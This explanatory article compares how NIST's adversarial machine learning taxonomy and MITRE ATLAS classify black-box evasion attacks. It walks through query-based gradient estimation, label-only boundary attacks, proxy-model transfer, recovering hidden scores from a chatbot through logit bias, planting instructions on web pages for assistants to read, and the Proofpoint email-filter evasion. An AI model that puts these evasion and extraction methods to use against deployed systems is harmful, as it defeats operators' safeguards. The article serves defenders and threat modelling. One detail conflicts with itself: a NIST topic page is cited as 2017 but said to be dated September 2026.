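# The black-box threat model in NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

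## How a model can be fooled without seeing inside it

In a black-box attack, someone tries to make a machine learning model go wrong without access to its parameters or training data, working only from its inputs and outputs. Two public references give security teams a vocabulary for such attacks: a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the nonprofit MITRE. Both draw on a decade of research, most of it on image classifiers, into how these attacks are possible.

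Suppose a photo-tagging service on the web lets users upload pictures. A neural network on the company's servers assigns each picture to one of a thousand categories, and the page shows a result such as "tabby cat, 82%". An attacker wants to alter a photo of a cat so that the service tags it as something else but a person still sees the same cat. The attacker can only submit pictures and read the results.

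That description is a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which engineers can use to judge a system. The attack is an evasion attack, which changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered picture is an adversarial example. Each submission is a query, "tabby cat" is the label (the model's final decision), and 82% is the score (its confidence). An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "toaster".

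In the white-box case, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and would start from the gradient, the slope of the cat score with respect to every color value in the picture. The gradient shows which values to raise and which to lower, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. In the gray-box case, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient, do without it, or take it from another model.

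### Estimating the slope from scores

Write the picture as a long list of numbers x, and the cat score as f(x). Let e_i be a picture that is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, and let h be a tiny amount. Then the slope at position i is roughly

g_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

To use the formula, an attacker raises one value by h and queries the model, then lowers the original value by h and queries again, and divides the difference in scores by 2h. If h is 0.01 and the scores are 0.818 and 0.822 respectively, the slope is −0.004/0.02, or −0.2, so raising that value lowers the model's score for "cat". In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this formula to build a working attack.

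A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and each takes two queries, so one full estimate of the slope takes 301,056 queries. Each estimate is enough for only one step, and an attack may need hundreds. Every real attacker has a query budget, the number of queries they can make before the service notices them, blocks them or becomes too expensive. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image filter that charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, one slope estimate costs more than $700.

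Nobody therefore estimates the slope for every value in the picture. Chen and Zhang's team updated 128 values at a time and favored the pixels near the main object. They also worked out the noise on a coarse 32 × 32 grid and then enlarged it to the picture's size, which left 3,072 values to estimate. The estimates don't need to be very precise for some attacks, which use only whether each slope is positive or negative.

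Ilyas and colleagues went further by nudging the whole picture at once. Add a faint pattern of random noise u, query, subtract the same pattern, query again. The difference between the two scores measures how steeply the score changes along that pattern, and an average over n patterns approximates the slope:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] · u_i

where σ is the strength of the noise. They tested it on Inception-v3, a network that takes 299 × 299 images, with a limit on how far any one value could move: 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. One full finite-difference estimate at that image size takes 536,406, so the entire attack came in at about a forty-sixth of the price of a single naive step.

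Other methods search without using the slope. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds it to the picture or subtracts it, using the score as a guide. The method fits in under 20 lines of code. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) recolors one randomly placed square of pixels at a time and keeps the change only if it narrows the gap between the true category's score and the highest score among the other categories. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the untargeted version used between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack.

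All of this assumes that the service returns scores freely. When Ilyas and colleagues used only the top label and its score, the median number of queries rose to 49,624. They also fooled Google's commercial image service, which returned scores for only a few categories. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the number of queries needed for one of those examples at roughly 20,000.

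### Finding the boundary from labels

If the service shows only a label, such as "tabby cat", and no percentage, tiny changes to the picture become useless. The label stays the same until the picture crosses the decision boundary, the point where one label changes to another. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to a picture many times and using the target label's average rank as a substitute score. The method worked on 90% of the images they tried and took a median of 2.7 million queries.

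An attacker can use fewer queries by searching for the boundary directly. The attacker starts with the cat photo and any picture that gets a different label, then queries the midpoint of the straight line of blends between them. If the answer is "cat", the boundary lies in the half farther from the cat photo; otherwise, it lies in the nearer half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original length.

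Bisection usually finds a poor adversarial example, a visible mixture of a cat and something else. The attacker then has to move along the boundary to a point closer to the original photo. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a random walk. Each step moves the image slightly sideways and then slightly toward the original, and is undone if the label reverts to "cat". They ran the attack against two commercial models from Clarifai, using only the returned names of brands and celebrities. Most of the altered pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, though some had slightly noticeable noise. The walk is slow, taking about 1.2 million queries per image to settle on one ImageNet network, although it found adversarial images with barely visible changes far sooner.

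Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get more out of each answer. From a point on the boundary they send a batch of random probes, starting with about 100. A probe counts +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is "cat", and the average of the probe directions, weighted by those signs, approximates the slope at the boundary. The attack steps that way, bisects back toward the original photo, and repeats. They measured the largest change to any one value on the same 0-to-1 scale, using 224 × 224 ImageNet photos. The medians were:

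| Attack, using labels only | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, untargeted | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about eleven minutes. A later method, *ADBA* (2024), uses fewer queries because it compares two directions by finding a distance at which one fools the model and the other doesn't, without locating the boundary exactly.

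In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The table makes that plausible for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. But for an attacker who needs the label "toaster" and sees only the model's labels, HopSkipJumpAttack still left a plainly visible change after 1,000 queries, about a third of the full brightness range.

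### Borrowing the slope from a proxy model

The attacker can also build their own model, whose gradient they can compute directly, and hope that inputs that fool it will fool the target too. This is called a transfer attack, and the attacker's model is called a proxy model (also a substitute, surrogate or shadow model). The attack works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries, though why they do is still partly an open question.

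Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for its customers. After 36 hours they had a model that was 94.97% accurate, but they had no information about its design. They then acted as attackers who could submit images and see the model's label for each, but not its confidence scores.

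The researchers started with a small set of digit images, in one version 100 that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and had the target label them. They trained a small proxy network on these labeled images. They then used the proxy's gradient to shift each image in the direction that changed the proxy's output fastest, added the new images to the set, had the target label them, and retrained the proxy. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 images into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400. Random noise had failed as training material, but images near the places where the target's label changes were much more useful for training the proxy.

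The proxy was a mediocre digit reader. The one grown from trackpad digits reached 67.00% accuracy, and one grown from 150 MNIST test images reached 81.20%. Even so, when Papernot's team computed adversarial examples on the proxies from MNIST's 10,000 test images, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% and 84.24% of them respectively. Against models they had trained at Amazon and Google, with a simpler proxy and only 800 queries, the rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. (Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries in this work as score-based. In fact Papernot's team used labels throughout, and threw away the probabilities that Amazon returned.)

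Slope estimates and boundary walks require new queries for each picture, whereas those 800 queries were enough to build a proxy that served for all 10,000 images. For an attacker who has many pictures to disguise and can make few queries, that is a very large reduction.

There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The attack was untargeted, and it could change each value by 0.3, six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues set. That much noise leaves a handwritten digit legible but would visibly degrade a photograph. Digits also make it easy to build a proxy, and Brendel and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet shown the method working on natural photographs. Papernot's own team found that the success rate fell to 1.31% when they trained a target on adversarial examples with changes as large as the attack's.

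Results are patchier outside images. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), a security practitioner's account, describes an attempt to get obfuscated PowerShell scripts past a detector. The modified scripts looked clean to proxy models trained on labels alone, but the real detector still flagged them. A more basic problem, which doesn't arise with pixels, is that an attack algorithm returns a list of altered measurements. Someone then has to write a script that has those measurements and still runs.

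An attacker with suitable data can train a proxy without using the target at all, or train several and look for an image that fools them all, then send the target only the finished image. No query limit can stop this. However, the attacker gets no feedback before the real attempt, and Ilyas and colleagues note that targeted examples in particular often fail to transfer.

### Why two organizations wrote a vocabulary

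By the late 2010s, researchers used "black-box" for attackers with different levels of access. Papernot's team used it for an attacker who saw only the model's labels. Ilyas and colleagues used it for one who saw the probability of every category, and treated seeing only labels as a further restriction. Chen and colleagues noted in *ZOO* that the definition varied, and used "no-box" for an attacker who could not query the target. A vendor's claim to resist black-box attacks could therefore refer to any of several levels of access.

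NIST, the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, treated this as a problem of terminology. In 2019 its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, released a draft taxonomy, NISTIR 8269, to establish "a common language" on which later standards and guidance could build. MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, approached it from the perspective of network defenders, who already used its ATT&CK catalog to classify intruders' behavior by goal and method. In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other organizations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which listed attacks on machine learning in the same format so that security analysts could place them beside the intrusions they knew. The matrix became ATLAS in 2021.

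## How NIST classifies attacker knowledge and query access

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge of a model separately from query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box, gray-box and black-box are levels of knowledge, and query access is one of six attacker capabilities. People often use "black-box attacker" to mean someone who has both little knowledge of the model and query access to it. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle and the attacker's goal.

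### Three levels of knowledge

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". The architecture is the network's design, and hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how large a step to take at each update. The attacker also knows about any defenses. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that these are very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst attacker it could face.

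A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" about the system. The attacker might be able to query the model, but has no other information about how the developers trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

The taxonomy's section on black-box evasion describes an attacker with no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or training data. This is a more usable test than "no knowledge at all", which, taken literally, fits almost no attacker. Someone attacking the photo-tagging service, for example, knows that it tags photographs and can see some of its categories.

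Gray-box attacks cover everything between white-box and black-box. An attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Other gray-box attackers have data distributed identically to the training data, or know the feature representation, which is the list of measurements that some systems compute from each input before the model sees it. Knowing the feature representation matters in fields such as cybersecurity, where a malware detector may reduce each file to a list of numbers. An attacker who knows what those numbers measure can tell which properties of the file to change.

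Vassilev and colleagues point to FAIL, a framework that Suciu and colleagues published in 2018, as a way to classify gray-box attacks. It describes an attacker on four dimensions: how many of the model's features the attacker knows (features), how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm (algorithm), how many of the training examples the attacker has (instances), and how many features the attacker can alter (leverage). In NIST's scheme, leverage would be a capability. An attacker can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, so two gray-box attackers may have very little in common.

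### Six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list these capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for instance to plant a hidden trigger.
- Testing data control: the attacker alters inputs to the deployed model, as in an evasion attack.
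- Label limit: the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. (This is really a restriction on the attacker.)
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses.
- Query access: the attacker submits queries to the model and receives predictions, either labels or confidence scores.

Most of the attacker capabilities NIST lists involve changing parts of a system, while being able to see those parts counts as knowledge. For example, someone who steals a copy of a model's weights (its parameters) but can't modify the deployed version has gained knowledge of the model but no control over it.

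Query access is an awkward case because it is a capability that an attacker can turn into knowledge with enough queries. Papernot's team did this when they trained a proxy model on a target's answers. Vassilev and colleagues class the use of queries to learn a model's details as a separate attack, called model extraction. A black-box threat model with query access therefore describes what the attacker knows at the start, and may be out of date after a few thousand queries.

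The two dimensions give four combinations:

| | Can query the target | Cannot query the target |
|---|---|---|
| Knows much | A company's own testers, who have the weights and a running copy of the service | A thief with the weights of a face-recognition model that runs only inside a guarded building |
| Knows little | A stranger who uploads pictures to the photo-tagging service | A stranger who trains a proxy on similar pictures and gets one try at the real system |

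Limiting queries to a photo-tagging service hinders an attacker who can only query it, but not one who has stolen the model's weights and can compute the gradient locally. Keeping the weights secret prevents that local computation, but doesn't stop an attacker from querying the service.

### Three attackers who are hard to place

An attacker with no inside knowledge of the target model may craft an adversarial example on a proxy model and try it once on the target, without querying it first. This transfer attack is black-box under the general definition, since a black-box attacker only "might" have query access. But the section on black-box evasion describes an attacker who queries the model, and the list of capabilities also puts black-box evasion under query access. Vassilev and colleagues discuss transfer in a separate section, as another method for attackers under "restrictive threat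 models", although their introduction to the same chapter includes transfer among the methods for black-box settings.

The most precise description covers both the attacker's knowledge and capabilities: little knowledge, control over the test input, and no query access. The term "black-box" alone omits the fact a defender most needs to know, that there will be no series of suspicious queries to detect.

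In the taxonomy's January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues also connect transfer with gray-box attackers, calling it the most popular gray-box method for poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training data to ruin a model's performance. A transfer attack can be gray-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker had when building the proxy. Papernot's team built one proxy starting from MNIST images, which came from the same collection as the target's training data, and another starting from digits they drew themselves. Under NIST's definitions, the first attacker looks gray-box and the second black-box, though the first attack did only slightly better.

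A product built on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is harder to classify if the model's developer has kept the training data private. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in their general definition of white-box, and they give an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data as an example of gray-box. Their section on white-box evasion, however, requires only the architecture and parameters, which this attacker has. That definition is better for evasion, because computing a gradient requires the parameters but not the training data. A team that classifies this attacker as gray-box and therefore expects a weaker evasion attack will be wrong.

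The answer changes if the company fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own data. The attacker then has the weights of a closely related model, which is gray-box knowledge on either reading, and can use that model as an unusually good proxy in a transfer attack. The company may also have added filters around the model that the attacker doesn't know about. Downloading the weights doesn't give the attacker control over the product, because changes to the downloaded copy don't affect the model on the company's servers.

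The last attacker knows the training data but not the weights, perhaps because the company trained a private model on a public dataset such as ImageNet. This attacker is also gray-box, since a black-box attacker has no information about the training. But the data only helps them train a proxy model, and an attack developed on the proxy may not transfer to the target. NIST's three-way split puts this attacker in the same category as one who has the weights but no data. The attacker with the weights has a much easier job because they can use the target's own gradient.

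### Black-box evasion, or NISTAML.025

The 2025 edition gives most attack classes a number. NISTAML.02 covers integrity violations, in which an attacker makes a system produce wrong results that suit the attacker's goals. This category includes evasion (NISTAML.022) and black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). The index lists the two at the same level, although the text treats black-box evasion as a kind of evasion. White-box evasion and transfer attacks have no numbers, so an incident record tagged only NISTAML.022 doesn't show how much the attacker knew.

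NIST's identifiers don't map neatly to attack categories. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a language model's input, is NISTAML.018. This number follows the pattern for availability attacks, but the index also lists it under integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three numbers, .011, .026 and .051, depending on where it appears. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x of the edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which contains all the predictive AI identifiers, and left the correction to a future revision. Any database that uses the identifiers will probably need updating.

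Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion into two classes by what the model returns. In score-based attacks, the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. In decision-based attacks, the attacker sees only the final label. The classes describe query access rather than knowledge, which is another reason a transfer attack without queries fits neither.

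### Where the figure of 1,000 queries comes from

For the statement that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, NIST's taxonomy cites one work, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, by Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020). They attacked image classifiers using only labels, on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and on ImageNet. In their formulation the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that satisfies

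‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = 0

where ε is the largest change allowed, and f is 0 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still right. They measured the size of the change in two ways, by the largest change to any single value and by the overall (Euclidean) distance from the original.

The attack searches by Bayesian optimization. A statistical model uses the results of all queries so far to predict how well each untried perturbation δ would work, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The attack then queries the δ with the greatest expected improvement over the best result so far. This method doesn't work well for a picture with 268,203 values, so the attack searches a much smaller space and enlarges the result. In one example, it chose only 972 numbers and expanded them into a faint pattern across a 224 × 224 photograph, which changed the predicted label from "studio couch" to "shoe store".

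The attack stops at its first success, so every earlier query has returned −1, whether the guess was close or far off. In effect, the search spreads its guesses over a small space of smooth patterns, many of which fool image classifiers.

None of this supports the word "typically" in NIST's sentence. Shukla and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries per picture and counted an attack as a failure if it ran out, so every success took 1,000 queries or fewer by design. Judging how often the attack works requires the share of pictures on which it succeeded and the ε it was allowed, and NIST's sentence includes neither. The paper's abstract reports only ratios, with a success rate 2 to 10 times higher than the best existing attacks and 10 to 20 times fewer queries. Those ratios don't show how often the attack succeeded, since an attack that doubles a 10% success rate still fails in four attempts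 out of five.

Shukla and colleagues also described their query budget as unusual, writing that earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries and that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied label-only attacks with fewer than 1,000. They noted that HopSkipJumpAttack still needed more than 10,000 queries to produce small changes. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the limit ε. HopSkipJumpAttack's median untargeted change after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so at least half of those attempts would have failed under the limit of 0.05 that Ilyas's team used.

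The evidence behind NIST's figure is that one label-only method often beat its rivals when all of them were limited to 1,000 queries. It's reasonable to conclude that a 1,000-query limit doesn't make a classifier safe, but not that most attackers succeed within it.

NIST's mistaken remark that Papernot's team used "score-based queries" may also come from Shukla and colleagues. They had already made the same statement in their review of earlier work and, like NIST, contrasted that method with papers that train several models and never query the target. The error could lead a reader to believe, wrongly, that hiding confidence scores stops an attacker from building a proxy.

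### Grading query access to generative models

For generative AI, such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues keep the three levels of knowledge and add that a black-box attacker may face deliberately obscured or misleading information. They describe query access in more detail than they do for classifiers, writing that it can vary in how much control the user has over generation and how rich the returned output is.

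A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Some services give users control over generation by letting them set the temperature, which governs how random the choice is, or apply a logit bias, a number added to the logit of a token the user chooses. A richer output might include the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, or several responses to the same prompt.

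The distinction between score-based and decision-based attacks covers only the richness of the output. Control can make up for a lack of it. Suppose that a service returns nothing but text, and at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, it answers "yes". The attacker wants to know how close it came to "no". They add a bias b to "no" and ask again. The answer changes when

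b > logit("yes") − logit("no")

If the answer is still "yes" at a bias of 4 and becomes "no" at 5, the gap is between 4 and 5, and the attacker can narrow it further by bisection. A gap of 4.5 would mean the model gave "yes" about 90 times the probability of "no" (e^4.5 ≈ 90), so the attacker would have recovered a score even though the service shows none.

A visitor to a chatbot's website and a developer with the full programming interface are both black-box attackers if they know nothing about how the company trained its model, but only the developer can run an attack that requires the full interface. A threat model for a language model therefore has to state which settings the attacker can change and what output the attacker receives.

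The attacker capabilities NIST lists for generative AI also include resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will later read. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's assistant to load it. This attacker may never query the target, like the attacker who makes a single attempt with a proxy.

### From the 2024 edition to the 2026 draft

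The definitions have shifted a little between editions:

| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacker has | "minimal knowledge" | "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" |
| Query access applies to | Models that a cloud provider manages | Any model, with cloud services as an example |
| Adversarial images | "must be imperceptible to humans" | "often designed to be imperceptible to humans" |
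| Numbered attack identifiers | No | Yes |
| Section on evasion in the real world | No | Yes |
| Queries that recent attacks need | Typically under 1,000 | Typically under 1,000 |

The new phrase about knowledge changes less than it seems to, because Vassilev and colleagues had already written in 2024 that the black-box attacker "has no knowledge of the AI system". The wider definition of query access matters more. Unlike the 2024 wording, it covers someone who buys an antivirus program and tests files against it on their own computer, with no cloud provider involved and nobody counting the queries. The looser wording on adversarial images covers the real-world cases in the 2025 edition, where people fooled face recognition with visible masks and wigs. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) lists the index of attacks among the substantial changes,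 along with an overview of how generative models learn.

On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft successor by Vassilev and colleagues, Special Publication 2400-102e2026, with comments due by December 18. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and adds a separate index for them. Agentic systems act on a model's output, for example by browsing the web or running code. "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces "AI". The draft's abstract otherwise follows the 2025 abstract almost word for word, so this looks like a change of name rather than a claim about the systems' capabilities. The current version of NIST's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), dated September 2026, also uses the term. The draft's abstract still lists attacker capabilities and attacker knowledge as separate parts of the taxonomy. The announcement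 doesn't mention black-box attacks or the figure of 1,000 queries.

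## How MITRE ATLAS records black-box evasion

NIST classifies attackers by what they know and can do, while MITRE organizes ATLAS by the steps attackers take. Suppose a stranger queries the photo-tagging service until they can train a copy of its model, alters a cat picture to fool the copy, and uploads the picture to the service. NIST would call the stranger a black-box attacker with query access. The attack falls under four entries in ATLAS: gaining access to the model, making a proxy model, crafting the picture and evading the model.

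### How MITRE organizes the catalog

A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's immediate goal, such as gathering information or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and many have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations are defenses against particular techniques, and case studies describe individual attacks as a series of techniques. Identifiers begin with AML, for adversarial machine learning. For example, AML.T0043 is the technique Craft Adversarial Data, and AML.T0043.001 is one of its sub-techniques.

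The July 2026 release of the catalog's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines 16 tactics. For the May release, CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. The training organization EC-Council also reports 35 mitigations. The May and July files have the same modification date, May 27, so those counts probably still held in July.

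The catalog launched with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives totals of 66, 46 and 33 for September 2025. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 companies, which expanded the coverage of AI agents and language models. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so citations of a count should name the release.

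MITRE adapted 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics from ATT&CK, its catalog of ordinary network intrusions. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS and are the most important for black-box attacks. AI Model Access covers everything from "full knowledge of the internals of the model" to access to the physical place where a system collects data. MITRE therefore treats knowledge as a kind of access, while NIST treats them separately. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a proxy or crafting an input. Attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

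### Four ways to craft adversarial data

MITRE defines adversarial data broadly. MITRE D3FEND's *Craft Adversarial Data*, a copy of the definition in MITRE's companion catalog of defenses, covers inputs that cause a wrong label, a missed detection or even higher energy use. A person will usually see nothing unusual in the input, but this isn't a requirement. The technique has four variants:

- White-box optimization (AML.T0043.000): the attacker has full access to the target model and optimizes the input on it directly. MITRE considers the resulting examples the most effective.
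- Black-box optimization (AML.T0043.001): the attacker works through the model's inference API, the interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions. This needs much less access but more queries, and the model's owner may be monitoring them.
- Black-box transfer (AML.T0043.002): the attacker uses white-box optimization on one or more proxy models, then tries the result on the target. API access is optional, but it lets the attacker check the result and improve the attack.
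- Manual modification (AML.T0043.003): the attacker changes by hand the parts of the input that they suspect the model relies on, perhaps by trial and error.

These categories mix two criteria. Transfer and the two kinds of optimization differ in the attacker's access to the target, whereas manual modification means that a person does the work instead of an algorithm. An attacker could use manual modification after studying the model's code or by guessing from outside, so its identifier doesn't show how much the attacker knew.

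### Which steps a defender can observe

Inference API access (AML.T0040) can be useful throughout an attack. In a 2024 copy of the entry from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, the attacker has "legitimate access", as any customer would. The attacker can use this access to learn the model's categories, prepare an adversarial example, and submit it.

An attacker can get a proxy model (AML.T0005) by training one on representative data, using an existing pre-trained model, or replicating the target through its API, according to *Create Proxy AI Model* on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS records. The description of replication in MISP, an open-source threat-sharing project, matches what Papernot's team did to MetaMind's model.

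For the photo-tagging service, the steps might look like this:

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | What the company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Inference API access (T0040) | Opens an account and uploads pictures | The account and its queries |
| Create Proxy AI Model (T0005) | Trains a model on public pictures or on the service's answers | Nothing with public pictures; with replication, the queries but not the training |
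| Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) | Alters the cat picture | Many queries in black-box optimization; nothing if the attacker works on a proxy |
| Verify Attack (T0042) | Checks that the altered picture works | A query if the attacker tests it on the service; nothing if they test it on a proxy |
| Evade AI Model (T0015) | Uploads the picture for its real purpose | The picture and a wrong label that the service treats as correct |

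A company can observe a query without recognizing it as part of an attack. Black-box optimization may produce thousands of similar images, but a verification query could be a single upload among millions. According to MITRE D3FEND, an attacker can verify an adversarial example and save it for later, so the company's only warning might come weeks before the attack.

Attackers also leave some traces outside the API. They look for public datasets and models that resemble the target's, and MITRE notes that an organization hosting such files itself may be able to see who accessed them. The organization has no such record when attackers download the files from someone else's website.

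The steps don't have to happen in the table's order. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a Microsoft red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, already had the target model and its data. The team crafted adversarial data offline with white-box optimization. It used an exposed API only afterward, to verify the examples on the production system and carry out the evasion, so someone watching the API would have seen only the finished examples.

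### How ATLAS differs from NIST's taxonomy

| | NIST, 2025 edition | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Attackers and kinds of attack | Steps in an attack |
| White-box | Full knowledge, including the training data | Full access to the target model |
| Black-box | Minimal or no knowledge | Access through an API, or work on a proxy |
| Gray-box | A separate level | No equivalent variant |
| Transfer attack | No identifier | AML.T0043.002 |
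| Scores and labels | Separate classes | Both under AML.T0043.001 |
| Copying a model through queries | Model extraction, a separate attack | AML.T0005.001, when the copy serves as a proxy |

MITRE gives transfer its own identifier, AML.T0043.002, so an analyst can record that the attacker worked on a proxy, which isn't possible with NIST's identifiers. But the identifier covers very different attackers. One might train a proxy on public pictures and never query the target, while another sends the target thousands of queries. A third might start from the open-weight model that the target's developer fine-tuned, which counts as gray-box knowledge under NIST's definitions. All three are "black-box" under MITRE's name for the technique, but an analyst can preserve some of the difference by also recording how the attacker made the proxy.

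MITRE's definition of black-box optimization is practical because a company can usually tell from its logs that someone attacked through the API, but may never learn what that person knew. The disadvantage is that the definition applies the same label to a stranger and a former employee who remembers the model's architecture, although the employee could use that knowledge to attack more efficiently.

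ATLAS defines white-box by access, so it also treats an unmodified open-weight model with private training data as white-box, a case NIST's definitions leave unclear. Under ATLAS, anyone who downloads the weights can use white-box optimization, even without the training data.

Using one identifier, AML.T0043.001, for both score-based and label-only attacks is harder to justify. It keeps the catalog simple, and an investigator can use it without knowing which outputs the attacker relied on, but the two kinds of attack can require very different numbers of queries. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack took more than 200 times as many queries with labels alone as with full scores. A threat model that uses the identifier should therefore also state what the API returns, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a given query limit is strict or generous.

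### What the maturity labels mean

In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity label to each technique to show how much evidence there is of its use. MITRE defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI system.

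PromptRiskDB marks black-box optimization, black-box transfer and white-box optimization as "demonstrated", and manual modification as "realized". Another republisher, insidejob, also marks transfer as "demonstrated" in *Black-Box Transfer*. According to these labels, real attackers have fooled AI systems with inputs they altered by hand, while the evidence for the algorithmic attacks in the research literature comes from tests.

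The labels measure evidence, and some attacks leave less evidence than others, so the algorithmic attacks aren't necessarily rare. An investigator who finds unexplained text pasted into a malicious file can recognize manual modification. But if an attacker prepares an image on a proxy model and submits it once, the resulting misclassification may look like an ordinary mistake, so a real transfer attack could easily go unreported. The labels also don't measure severity or how often a technique succeeds.

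A parent technique's label may not apply to all of its variants. PromptRiskDB marks Craft Adversarial Data "realized", even though it gives that label to only one of the four variants. Readers of a risk assessment that cites only AML.T0043 could conclude that criminals are known to use black-box optimization. MITRE's own file likewise labels searching open technical databases "demonstrated", but two of the three sub-techniques, searching journals and searching technical blogs, are only "feasible".

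It can also be hard to tell "feasible" from "demonstrated". Brendel and colleagues were academic researchers, but they attacked commercial models that Clarifai was running, so their work could support either label under MITRE's definitions. Insidejob makes the distinction less clear by explaining "demonstrated" as shown "in research or controlled environments".

### Proofpoint's email filter

The Proofpoint and Cylance cases were research demonstrations, which PromptRiskDB's copies of the ATLAS records mark as exercises. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes how researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of an email filter's model and used the copy to get malicious emails past the real filter. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

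According to the AI vulnerability database AVID, the filter scored each word in an email and treated the message as spam if its overall score was too low. The product also left scores in the email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Vulners' *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public list of known software flaws, describes how someone could collect these scores, train a copycat model and use it to learn how to write emails that the real filter would score favorably.

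The researchers needed only emails and the scores the filter had given them, not the model's design or training data. In NIST's terms, this was a black-box attack with query access that returned scores, followed by transfer from a proxy model. The researchers queried the filter through the email system, which Proofpoint hadn't designed for that purpose.

The closest match in ATLAS is model replication, followed by black-box transfer and then evasion. The match is imperfect because MITRE defines transfer as optimizing an input on the proxy, whereas published descriptions of this case emphasize "insights" from the copy that helped the researchers craft emails. Crafting emails this way partly resembles manual modification.

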